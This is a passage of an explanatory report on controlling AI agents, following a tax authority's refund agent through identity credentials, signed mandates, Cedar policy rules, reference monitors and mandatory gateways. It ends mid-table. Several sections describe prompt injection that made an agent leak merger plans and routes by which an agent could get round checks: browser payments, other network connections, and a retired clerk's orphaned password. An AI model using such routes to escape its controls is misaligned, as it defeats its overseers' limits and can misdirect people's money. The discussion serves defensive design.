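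Suppose the refund agent examines claims but leaves the transfers to a separate payment agent. Authority then makes two hops:

| Hop | Who signs the permission | Who receives it | What it allows | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of refunds | Refund agent | Refunds in today's batch, up to 5,000 euros each | 18:00 |
| 2 | Refund agent | Payment agent | One refund of 1,840 euros to the account in the taxpayer register | 14:10 |

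Each permission names the recipient's public key. The payment agent sends both permissions with its order. The payment system confirms that the head of refunds signed the permission for hop 1 and had the right to grant it. It then confirms that the holder of the key named in that permission signed the permission for hop 2, and that the sender holds the key named in the hop 2 permission. Finally, it checks that the order is within every limit and that nobody has revoked either permission.

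Because the payment system applies all the limits together, a new link can only narrow the authority. If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the head of refunds allowed and *P*₂ the set that the refund agent allowed, the payment agent may take only the actions in both, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂. If an injected instruction makes the refund agent write 6,000 euros into its permission, the payment system will still refuse anything above 5,000, because the head of refunds allowed no more than that.

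The log can now record that the payment agent paid 1,840 euros on behalf of the refund agent, under a permission that the head of refunds signed that morning. Pindrop, a fraud-detection company that also commented on NIST's paper, calls this kind of record a "delegation provenance chain".

The arrangement fails if the refund agent passes its own token to the payment agent. The payment agent can then pay any refund in the batch, up to 5,000 euros, until 18:00, although its task was a single payment of 1,840 euros. The log records the refund agent, so the investigator can't tell that the payment agent acted, which is the same problem as with the borrowed account. If the payment agent misbehaves, the authority can stop it only by withdrawing the refund agent's token, which halts the whole batch. DPoP would prevent this unless the refund agent also shared its private key, which the payment agent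 would need to use the token.

Signed chains of this kind are less mature than ordinary access tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Transaction Tokens, an exploratory specification for carrying authority along a chain of people and agents while reducing it at each step.

Narrow permissions can also add up to a broad one. Suppose the authority has another agent that is allowed to correct account numbers in the taxpayer register. Neither it nor the payment agent can do much harm alone, but together they can send a refund to any account. Checking one chain at a time would miss this risk, which Kurtz and Krawiecka also point out.

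### NIST's unfinished project

In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project on agents inside organisations, for office work, security, and software development. They leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, because an organisation has less control over them. The project would therefore cover the tax authority's refund agent but not an agent that a taxpayer uses to change an account number. It would produce a practice guide with example systems that the NCCoE would build in its laboratories from commercial products.

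Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task. They also ask how to issue, update and revoke keys, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to link an agent's identity to that of a person who approves something. Perhaps the most difficult question is how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict those needs. The refund agent is an easy case because it always does the same few things. A general office agent may need the calendar for one task and the contracts database for the next, so its deployer has to choose between broad access and frequent requests for more.

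The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference programme for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. This indicates considerable interest but not agreement, and some responses came from companies with a commercial interest, including SpruceID and Pindrop, which each recommended an approach close to their own business. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, asked for logs that clearly distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

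Fisher and Galluzzo draw on these comments in their August post, which covers the difficulties with consumers more openly than the concept paper. They write that a company has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators linked to their users, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

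The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project has replaced "AI" in its title with "SI", for Super Intelligence. The November programme, nine months after the concept paper, still described the demonstration project as planned, so NIST had yet to show a working example.

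### A central register or portable credentials

An organisation can keep its own list of agents, but the list doesn't help a bank or ministry that receives a request from somebody else's agent. One solution is a state register. Estonia has gone furthest with this, although its plan has shrunk considerably.

In June 2026, the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* announced "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations. Liina Vahtras, then head of the e-Residency programme, explained the idea in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*. A person would receive a registered number and link one or more agents to it. The law would treat an agent's actions as the operation of a machine, and that person would be liable for them. The person could let an agent prepare a payment but not approve it, limit that permission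 to one day or one transaction, and withdraw it without changing their own credentials.

By September, the plan no longer involved anything like a personal identification code. Anni Lehari, who leads the Estonian Information System Authority's Aruait project on agents in public services, told ERR News that the June announcement had been a communications tactic. By late October, Vahtras, now minister of economic affairs, was promoting an "agent code", which people could register voluntarily in a central database. Companies could not register agents at first, and each person could register only one. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Parliament still had to consider it.

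Limiting each person to one agent may be an improvement. If three agents share a code, a bank can tell whom they act for but not which one sent the order.

Cybernetica, a company that helped to build Estonia's digital state, submitted eleven pages of objections to the bill. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a means of authentication as strong as the Estonian ID card, and that a weaker one would lower the security of the whole system. This seems right, because a number in a database only identifies the agent, and anyone who knows the number could claim to be that agent. Vahtras replied that work on the technology is running in parallel, that changes in the law often hold innovation back, and that an unused law would do little harm if the technical part failed. She may be right about the harm, but Parliament would be voting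 on a register before anyone knows how an agent will prove that it is the registered one.

The other solution is a credential that the agent carries. Decentralised identifiers, a standard from the web standards body W3C, let an agent prove its identity without a central registration authority. For example, a bank could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to an agent acting for a certain customer. Another company could then verify the bank's signature without looking up the customer. Slides in ITU's *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world* suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could supply such statements for agents. This approach avoids reliance on a single identity provider, but every recipient has to decide which signers to trust. Recipients also need a way to check whether a signer has withdrawn a statement, usually by consulting a list that someone maintains.

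Other schemes are more limited. CPO Magazine describes efforts to label agents through the internet's domain name system, and a toolkit from the company World that lets an agent prove that a human manages it. Such proof may help a website filter out bots, but the tax authority could not use it to identify whom to hold liable.

Privacy is a reason to prefer portable credentials. If every bank, clinic and ministry looks up agents in one database, whoever runs it could learn who uses an agent, with which services and how often. Estonia's code is meant for private as well as public services, so the operator could collect many such records. ERR News lists the Data Protection Inspectorate among the bill's critics but doesn't give its reasons.

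A defender of the register could reply that it only needs to store the link between a code and a person, and that the law can limit who looks up that link and how long records of those lookups are kept. Deleting the records quickly would protect users but make misuse of the register harder to detect. Portable credentials can also compromise privacy, because if an agent shows the same identifier to a bank and a clinic, the two can match their records. The objection to the register is weak for a tax refund, since the tax authority has to know who the taxpayer is. It is much stronger for ordinary purchases and private services, where a shop may only need to know that somebody answers for the agent.

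A state could combine a register of responsible people with short-lived portable credentials for their agents. This would also suit agents that exist for only a few minutes, which would be hard to list individually in a central register. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes Aruait, a two-year project with a budget of one million euros that will test how a public service can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project runs until April 2028 and will test one complete service process, which may provide some evidence on this approach.

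### A valid identity and a bad payment

None of this would have prevented the loss of the 1,840 euros, and neither would the identity controls that the six cyber security agencies recommend. Every credential and signature is valid, so the payment system sends the money to the thief. The log records which agent acted and for whom. That will shorten the investigation, but the taxpayer is no better off until the authority accepts responsibility.

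An agent can be correctly identified and still act unwisely. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, supports codes for agents but told ERR News that "identity itself does not protect against mistakes". Several commenters on the NIST post made the related point that a system can identify every agent and approve every access, yet still fail to track whether an agent is doing what its user originally authorised.

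Identity also doesn't show that nobody has manipulated the agent. A prompt injection changes what the agent does without changing its keys, so an agent following an attacker's instructions still authenticates as before. A scoped identity can limit the damage. SpruceID recommends that an agent should have to ask a person or another authorised agent for any additional permissions, in a self-contained request. A manipulated refund agent could then misdirect refunds up to its limit, but it could not give itself access to the payroll.

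Even this depends on how well the organisation manages its other credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with strict limits may still exploit a vulnerability or come across an orphaned credential, one that still works although nobody is responsible for it. If the refund agent found the password of a clerk who retired last year and used it to make a payment, the payment would appear in the log under the clerk's name.

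## How can permission be written so that a machine can check it?

A refund agent with a valid identity still needs limits written in a form that software can apply. Engineers sometimes call these written limits a contract, which can mislead because a contract can be enforced in two ways. Software can check each action against the terms beforehand and block any that breaks them, while a court upholds the terms afterwards, usually by ordering somebody to pay.

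An arrangement can be enforceable by software but not in court, or the reverse. The tax authority's software could block a refund that the authority legally owes. If the authority also used an agent to place orders, a court could hold it to an order that its software should have blocked.

### A mandate for the refund agent

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable permission that sets out what an agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a design named after the contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts for another. With invented values, the refund agent's mandate might look like this:

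| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `M-2026-1007` |
| Principal | Head of refunds, for the tax authority |
| Agent | `refund-agent-07`, with its public key and its software and model versions |
| Scope: tool | `pay_refund` |
| Scope: parameters | Amount from 0.01 to 2,000 euros |
| Scope: oversight | Automatic, without a person's confirmation |
| Scope: quota | 150,000 euros in total |
| Conditions | Only from the refunds server, only for income-tax refunds |
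| Validity | 7 October 2026, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Delegation | One level, to the payment agent |
| Signature | The head of refunds signs all the fields above |

The agent's credential allows refunds of up to 5,000 euros, but a payment has to satisfy both the credential and the mandate, so the lower of the two limits applies.

Racioppi allows only a few kinds of parameter limit: an exact value, a list of values, a range of numbers, the first characters of an identifier, and the presence or absence of a field. Each takes one line to explain. These limits are deliberately much less expressive than a programming language, because a mandate that could contain any program would be as hard to audit as a program.

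When the agent calls `pay_refund`, the call goes to the gateway, and the decision takes four steps:

1. The policy engine verifies the signature on the mandate, and on any mandate from which it derives, and checks that nobody has revoked them.
2. It checks the time and the other conditions.
3. It looks for an entry in the scope that covers this tool, whose limits all hold and whose quota is not used up.
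4. If that entry is marked automatic, the payment goes ahead. If it is marked for confirmation, the payment waits for a person. In every other case, the engine refuses.

The last step is called deny by default. An expired mandate, an unknown tool or a signature that the engine cannot verify leads to a refusal.

The 1,840-euro refund would pass all four steps and go to the thief. The parameter limits apply only to the inputs of the call, and the conditions apply only to its surroundings, such as the time and the server. Neither covers a fact from the taxpayer register, such as the date the account number changed. The authority could add that date as an input to `pay_refund`, but the agent would then supply it, and could supply the wrong date if it had misread the file.

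A mandate can authorise further mandates. As in the earlier chain of permissions, each new one can only narrow the authority, and it may not replace a required confirmation with automatic approval. Quotas are harder to pass on. Suppose the refund agent gives two payment agents a quota of 150,000 euros each. Neither quota exceeds the original, but together the two agents could pay out 300,000 euros unless they share one counter. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design point.

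The head of refunds revokes a mandate by signing a notice that contains the mandate's identifier. The gateway refuses all calls if its list of revocations is older than a set limit, such as one minute, so an agent whose mandate has been revoked cannot keep paying for much longer than that. The head of refunds can also approve an action after the software has refused it or referred it to a person. This ratification adds a signed entry to the log and leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

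*Mandato* contains a design and an evaluation plan but no measured results. Racioppi writes that the system is still being built from a specification with over 170 requirements. One target is for the check to add no more than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Racioppi also wants to measure what share of the permissions pilot users need can be written in the limited language. A rule about recently changed accounts would be a good test case.

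### A contract for one payment

The mandate covers a whole day of refunds. An execution contract covers one proposed action, and ideally describes its target, preconditions, expected result and way of undoing it. He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, use the term for something smaller. In their protocol, the agent submits a proposal, and software adds facts from the live system and checks the proposal against written rules. If it passes, the software generates a contract

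*C* = (*a*, *r*, *t*),

where *a* is the permitted action, *r* the resource it may affect and *t* the time limit. The software then issues a short-lived credential that works only within these bounds. In the prototype for Amazon's cloud, for instance, an agent with approval to shut down one server gets a credential for that server only.

For the refund, the three fields would not be enough:

| Element | Content for the refund | Part of He and Yu's contract? |
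|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay exactly 1,840 euros | Yes, but the amount has to be part of the action |
| Resource | This refund claim and this account | Yes |
| Time limit | 14:10 | Yes |
| Preconditions | The refund is unpaid and the account number has not changed since the check | No |
| Expected result | One payment, after which the authority owes the taxpayer nothing | No |
| Way of undoing it | Ask the bank to recall the money, which may fail | No |

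He and Yu do examine the state of the system, but they do so before issuing the contract. Suppose a contract with only the three fields is issued at 14:05, and a clerk pays the same refund by hand at 14:06. The contract would still allow the second payment, but a gateway that rechecked the preconditions just before paying would refuse it. The last row cannot get the money back, but it is still useful because it shows whoever sets the limits that this action may be irreversible.

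He and Yu report tests of their prototype, while Racioppi reports none. They repeatedly submitted 10,000 concurrent proposals, and the prototype produced identical contracts and logs each time. Checking a proposal against the rules took 11 milliseconds on average. In two simulated incidents, the prototype stopped an agent from deleting a server that other services still needed and from shrinking a cluster of servers at peak traffic. The speed is encouraging, but the two incidents are weak evidence of safety because somebody had already written rules against these dangers. He and Yu also do not report how often the prototype refuses a legitimate action.

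### The missing rule

The tax authority can protect the 1,840 euros by writing a rule about recent account changes. He and Yu's prototype uses Cedar, a policy language from Amazon. Their published example forbids an agent to change a business's opening status within an hour of a human change, if the agent's trust score is below 0.8. A refund rule can follow the same pattern:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent-07",
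  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= 200000
};

forbid (
  principal in Role::"Agent",
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.days_since_account_change < 30
};
```

The first part lets the refund agent pay up to 2,000 euros. The second stops every agent from paying into an account whose number changed less than 30 days ago. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`, and the engine refuses any request that matches neither. The account number changed three days ago, so the engine refuses the payment.

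This works only if the gateway gets the date from the taxpayer register and not from the agent. Cedar also skips any rule that needs a fact it lacks, so if the register is down and no date arrives, it skips the `forbid` and the `permit` lets the payment through. It would be safer to move the condition into the `permit`, so that an agent may pay only if at least 30 days have passed. Without a date, Cedar would then skip the `permit` and refuse the payment by default.

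The rule also refuses a taxpayer who really has changed banks. In He and Yu's approach, rule writers can mark a rule to refer the case to a person, which seems better here than refusing outright.

### From a statute to a rule

The authority didn't invent its powers, so the rule should also match the law. Suppose that a statute reads: "The authority shall pay an overpaid amount without undue delay into the account that the taxpayer has designated. It may withhold payment while there is reasonable doubt about who designated the account." A programmer would look for a fact in the authority's systems to stand for each phrase:

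| Words of the statute | What the software checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "an overpaid amount" | The tax ledger shows a credit | Little, if the ledger is right |
| "the account that the taxpayer has designated" | The account number in the register | A number entered by a thief counts as designated |
| "reasonable doubt" | The number changed less than 30 days ago | A judgement becomes a date |
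| "may withhold" | The engine refuses | A choice becomes automatic |
| "without undue delay" | Nothing | The duty to pay disappears |

Most of the trouble comes from the word "reasonable". An official who doubted the account number could phone the taxpayer, notice that the new bank is in a town the taxpayer has just moved to, and pay the same day. Under the 30-day rule, this taxpayer has to wait, and a thief who waits 31 days gets the money. Lawmakers use such words so that somebody will consider circumstances that no one listed in advance. For example, one article of the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, depends on whether a party could "reasonably" have expected what its system did. The accompanying guide lists factors such as the type of transaction and the usual practice in the trade, but leaves the list open. Software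 can collect facts about some of these factors, but it has no agreed way to weigh them.

A programmer who settles on 30 days has made a legal decision, and somebody with the authority to interpret the statute should approve it.

Each exception needs its own rule and a reliable source of facts. For example, if the taxpayer has died, the money may belong to the estate, and if the taxpayer is bankrupt, a court may have ordered the authority to pay someone else. Deny by default offers some protection when a programmer forgets an exception, provided that the permissions are narrow. But when the law imposes a duty to pay, an engine that refuses every unusual refund may repeatedly break the statute, even if it never makes a wrong payment.

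Rules can also conflict, and every policy language has a way to resolve the conflict. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. In Racioppi's published formula, one matching entry marked automatic allows a call even if another entry forbids it. This may be an oversight, but it means the authority could get opposite results from the same two rules in the two systems. Lawyers resolve conflicts in other ways, such as preferring a specific provision to a general one. If the statute had an exception requiring immediate payment to taxpayers in hardship, a lawyer would probably apply it despite the general power to withhold. In Cedar, the 30-day prohibition would still apply unless its author had written the exception into it.

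A policy engine can also apply its rules correctly and still allow a payment that should have been blocked. The limit in the rule is 200,000 because the amounts are in cents. If the payment software supplies amounts in euros, the agent can pay out up to 200,000 euros at a time, and the log will list every payment as compliant. Tests with old cases that officials have already decided would catch this error quickly, but they are less likely to reveal that a rule is missing because nobody thought of it. He and Yu acknowledge that their protocol depends on people foreseeing which rules to write. They suggest that software could infer rules from past events, but leave this to future work.

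The code and the law therefore remain separate texts. The refund rule helps the authority apply the statute, but a taxpayer who goes to court will rely on the statute itself. Similarly, UNCITRAL's guide notes that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere, although under the Model Law a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code.

### Who is bound when an agent agrees to something?

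Suppose the tax authority's purchasing agent orders 400 laptops for an office that needs 40. The supplier's software accepts the order at once, and no person at either organisation has seen it.

In the United States, the main law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which predates today's agents. The law firm Proskauer's overview, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Massachusetts version, published by the state's General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. So the lack of human review would not release the buyer from the laptop order.

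The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold its user responsible for the results. For example, if a person's computer orders goods when it receives certain stock information, the order counts as that person's act. The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within their preset instructions. They foresaw that later ones might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

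The Act also has a rule on errors, but it covers mistakes made by individuals, not by electronic agents. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can escape the consequences if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistake, so the buyer of the 400 laptops would generally have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

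UNCITRAL's Model Law deals more directly with systems that behave unpredictably. The commission adopted it in July 2024 as a text for states to enact, so it does not bind anyone by itself. It applies to deterministic and non-deterministic systems and allows contracts that no person reviewed. Article 7 attributes an automated action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide's suggested factors for identifying this person are who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. The order for 400 laptops would therefore most likely be attributed to the tax authority, even if a vendor runs the agent as a service. Attribution doesn't settle liability, which the Model Law leaves to other rules. The Model Law also leaves open whether the authority could recover its loss from the vendor.

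Under Article 7, an action remains the user's even if the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the supplier could not rely on the order if the authority could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the authority did not expect it. If the authority had bought 40 laptops from the same supplier every autumn for ten years, it would have a good argument on the second point. A new customer would have a much weaker argument, because the supplier would have no reason to find an order for 400 laptops odd. The parties can agree to allocate this risk differently.

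Article 10 adds that, unless the law provides otherwise, using an automated system is no excuse for breaking a legal rule.

### Liability without a contract

A deployer can also owe money even if its software made no agreement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same website said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline later refused the refund.

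Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that did not require the chatbot to have made a contract. It did not decide that the chatbot had bound the company to a promise, though people sometimes describe the case that way. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The damages were the difference between the price of the flights and the reduced fare.

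The case gives only modest support for holding companies responsible for the actions of their AI agents, because the chatbot only supplied information, the sum was small, and Air Canada did not submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Still, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells a customer but not for a payment its software sends.

California has ruled out one version of Air Canada's argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers vendors as well as deployers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation.

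The law does not make anyone automatically liable, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company whose agent sent a customer's refund to a thief could not argue that the agent had decided alone, but it could argue that the theft was unforeseeable or that the thief was to blame. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to systems that behave unpredictably. The final text does little about this, because it expressly lets defendants raise foreseeability.

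### A signed mandate as evidence

In most of these disputes, somebody has to prove what the deployer had allowed. Suppose the supplier sues for the price of the 400 laptops, and the authority replies that its agent had permission to order no more than 50. Without a mandate, the court would have to reconstruct the agent's permission from staff memories and from software settings, which may have changed since. A signed mandate would show who set the limit, what it was and when it applied.

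Racioppi wants principals to sign with qualified electronic signatures or seals, which EU law regulates and only supervised providers can support. The head of purchasing would then find it hard to deny having signed. Under the American Act, a party can use any evidence, including evidence about a security procedure, to prove that an electronic record came from a particular person. The Act attaches no presumption to such procedures, so a court would still decide how much weight a signature deserves.

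A limit of 50 laptops might not help the authority if the supplier never saw it. When a human agent exceeds their powers, the principal can still be bound if its own conduct led the other side to believe the agent had those powers. A court might reason similarly about software. The authority would be in a stronger position if its agent had sent the mandate with the order, because the supplier could then have compared the quantity ordered with the limit.

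Businesses could make this comparison part of their agreement. Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to a procedure that the parties have agreed on, so a buyer and a supplier could agree that an order counts as the buyer's only if it comes with a valid mandate that covers it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved.

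Racioppi's stronger claim, that signing a mandate is itself a legal act of delegation, is doubtful, and Racioppi concedes that it is "not settled doctrine". Delegation in civil law gives one person the power to act for another, but the American Act and UNCITRAL's guide both treat software as a tool, and the guide adds that automated systems have no legal personality. On that view, the head of refunds who signs a mandate only records how the authority chose to set up its tool, and does not appoint the agent as a representative. The mandate would still be useful evidence, since a court often needs to know how somebody set up a tool that caused harm.

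The mandate can also be evidence against the deployer. If the authority had used the mandate without the Cedar rule, the taxpayer's lawyer could show the court that the head of refunds had let the agent pay up to 2,000 euros without confirmation and had set no condition for new account numbers. The authority could then hardly claim that the agent had exceeded its permission when it paid the 1,840 euros.

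## Where must the check sit so that an agent cannot act without it?

The rule against paying into recently changed accounts protects the 1,840 euros only if every payment has to pass through the software that applies the rule. The tax authority could put the rule in any of four places, and each leaves a different way to bypass it.

| Where the rule sits | What applies it | How the refund could still go out |
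|---|---|---|
| In the agent's prompt | The model | The model overlooks the rule or follows an injected instruction |
| In the agent's program | Code that runs before each tool call | The agent pays through a browser or a script instead of the tool |
| On the agent's computer | A monitor on all traffic in and out | The same login works from another computer |
| In front of the payment system | A gateway that alone holds the payment credential | The payment system still accepts some other credential |

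The gateway is the strongest option because the authority can close the remaining gap itself, by making the payment system refuse every other credential.

### Rules in the prompt and in the agent's program

A rule in the prompt is weak because the model that might break it is also the only thing applying it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules with a monitor outside the model. In one test, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, and its prompt told it not to leak data. The document contained an instruction, presented as a mandatory compliance audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent followed the document's instruction in all five trials. With the monitor running, nothing leaked in 15 trials. In another test, agents needed a supervisor's approval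 to query a database of drug labels. They made 40 unapproved queries over 15 trials without the monitor, and none with it.

Newer models also break written rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, with the airline's rules in the prompt. A monitor that enforced the rules as code blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 task-model pairs, over four attempts at each. Some of these blocks may come from errors in translating the rules into code. But the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the monitor, which suggests that most of the blocks were correct.

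An outside monitor can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, one monitor cut successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. If a tax authority's agent stopped completing a quarter of the legitimate refunds it used to complete, the authority would soon come under pressure to loosen the rules.

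This monitor hooks into the agent's program at the points where it calls tools or sends web requests. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can bypass it by opening a network connection in some other way. *Kairos* (2026) instead places the monitor at the computer's input and output, where it observes every channel, not only the actions that the agent declares. But a monitor at this level has to infer that a particular web request is a refund of 1,840 euros. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block.

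### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that a program cannot avoid is much older than AI agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) credits Anderson (1972) with the reference monitor, a component that intercepts requests and allows or blocks each one before it takes effect. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists three classical properties of such a monitor. For the refund, they would mean:

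- Complete mediation: every payment order goes through the monitor, including one that the agent sends through a browser.
- Tamper-proofness: the agent cannot change the 30-day rule, replace the software that applies it or erase the record of a refusal.
- Verifiability: the monitor is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

Verifiability is a good reason not to use a second language model as the final check, but it is difficult to achieve. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions carry machine-checked proofs, but it can enforce only rules that someone has written. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gateway of about 4,200 lines of code, which an auditor could read in about a week, but the gateway also relies on a database and the cloud provider's access controls, which are far larger.

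### From proposal to payment

That gateway is half of a larger design that He and Yu (2026) developed in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* for agents that run cloud systems. "Sovereign" here means that the institution keeps control of its own rules, signing keys and credentials. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews several other systems that check an agent's action just before it happens. He and Yu's design differs from these by separating the decision to admit an action from carrying it out.

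He and Yu's examples include firewall changes and data exports. Applied to the refund, the sequence would run like this:

1. The agent proposes to pay 1,840 euros into the taxpayer's account. It holds no payment credential, so the proposal alone changes nothing.
2. A compiler turns the proposal into an execution contract, *C*. Unlike the three-field contract in He and Yu's OpenKedge, this one also has to contain preconditions, the expected result and a way of undoing the action.
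3. An evidence collector fetches the relevant facts, *E*, such as the credit in the tax ledger and the date on which the account number changed. It then computes their hash, *H*(*E*), called the evidence digest.
4. A policy engine applies the authority's rules. Depending on how much harm the action could do, it may also require votes from automated validators or signatures from people.
5. If every required check succeeds, a component called the airlock signs a certificate, Ω. This contains the contract, the evidence digest, any approvals, a validity period, the version of the rules and a revocation number.
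6. The gateway verifies the certificate and compares it with the current situation.
7. The gateway obtains a credential limited to this payment, pays, and signs a record of the outcome for the log.

Time passes between steps 5 and 6, and the agent or an attacker may interfere in the meantime. The gateway therefore makes six comparisons before it requests a credential:

| Check | When the gateway would refuse the refund |
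|---|---|
| Signature | The agent has written its own certificate |
| Contract | The certificate is for 1,840 euros but the order is for 18,400 |
| Validity | The certificate expired at 14:10 and the order arrives at 14:12 |
| Revocation | The authority withdrew outstanding certificates at 14:07 |
| Policy version | The authority introduced the 30-day rule at 14:08 |
| Changed state | Somebody changed the account number at 14:06 |

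The revocation check uses a counter. Each certificate records the counter's value at signing, and the gateway refuses the certificate if the counter has since gone up. This is faster than searching a long list of withdrawn certificates. But the counter in *Sovereign Execution Broker* is global, so raising it to stop one bad refund also cancels every good one still waiting for payment.

He and Yu summarise the design in five invariants, meaning conditions that must hold for every action:

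| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The gateway executes nothing that the airlock has not admitted | `Execute(Ω) ⇒ Admit(C)` |
| It executes only the contract inside a certificate with a valid airlock signature | `Execute(Ω) ⇒ Verify(pk, Ω, σ) ∧ C ∈ Ω` |
| An approval covers one contract and one set of evidence | `Approve(C, H(E)) ⇒ Sign(Γ, C ‖ H(E))` |
| The airlock admits a contract only after all the checks its risk requires | `Admit(C) ⇒ VerifyPath(C, CertPath(C))` |
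| A certificate works only within its validity period and until the next revocation | `Execute(Ω) ⇒ ρ_rev = ρ_active ∧ t_exec ∈ T_valid` |

Here `pk` is the airlock's public key, `σ` is its signature, `Γ` is an approval, and `‖` joins two pieces of data. The two `ρ` values are the revocation number in the certificate and the current revocation number.

The gateway acts only on a certificate with a valid signature, only the airlock can produce that signature, and the airlock signs only after the required checks. This proves that anything the gateway executes has gone through the checks. The checks themselves may still be inadequate, and He and Yu acknowledge this limit for policies that are incomplete or out of date.

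### Refusing every other credential

All of this assumes that the target system accepts changes only from the gateway. If the payment system also accepts orders from the agent's own account, the agent can skip all seven steps, and the five invariants cover only the payments that go through the gateway. As He and Yu write, "an admission certificate is not enforcement". Without a mandatory gateway, a certificate only provides a record to read afterwards.

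They describe how to make the assumption true on two platforms. On Amazon's cloud, an organisation-wide rule denies risky changes to any caller except the gateway, and the agents' accounts can only read data and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, agents' accounts have no right to create, change or delete protected resources. A second component rejects any change without a certificate number that matches the gateway's records.

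The credential the gateway obtains may still be too broad. Amazon's access rules can limit it to one firewall but perhaps not to one port on that firewall, and the credential lasts for at least 15 minutes. In such cases, the request has to go through a proxy that compares every detail with the contract. If no component can enforce one of the contract's limits, the gateway refuses the request. Similarly, a payment system might have a credential for "refunds" but none for "this refund of 1,840 euros". The gateway should then send the order itself and never give the agent the credential.

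The assumption is hardest to satisfy where people do the same work as the agent. If clerks can still pay refunds by hand, the payment system accepts their logins too, and an agent that finds a clerk's password can bypass the gateway. The authority could send the clerks' payments through the gateway as well, or require a physical card that an agent cannot use. Old systems make this harder, because someone has to find every account that can still make a payment. He and Yu admit that the transition is complex. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts its check in a proxy in front of the agent's tools and leaves routes around the proxy out of scope.

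### What the prototypes did in tests

He and Yu tested a prototype of the Sovereign Assurance Boundary on a single workstation. Three engineers independently labelled 500 contracts (200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for data handling) with the decision they expected. The prototype worked through the set five times, making 2,500 admission attempts. It actually signed certificates, applied rules and wrote to a log, but software adapters simulated the target systems, and the cloud evidence came from captured or synthetic records.

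| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
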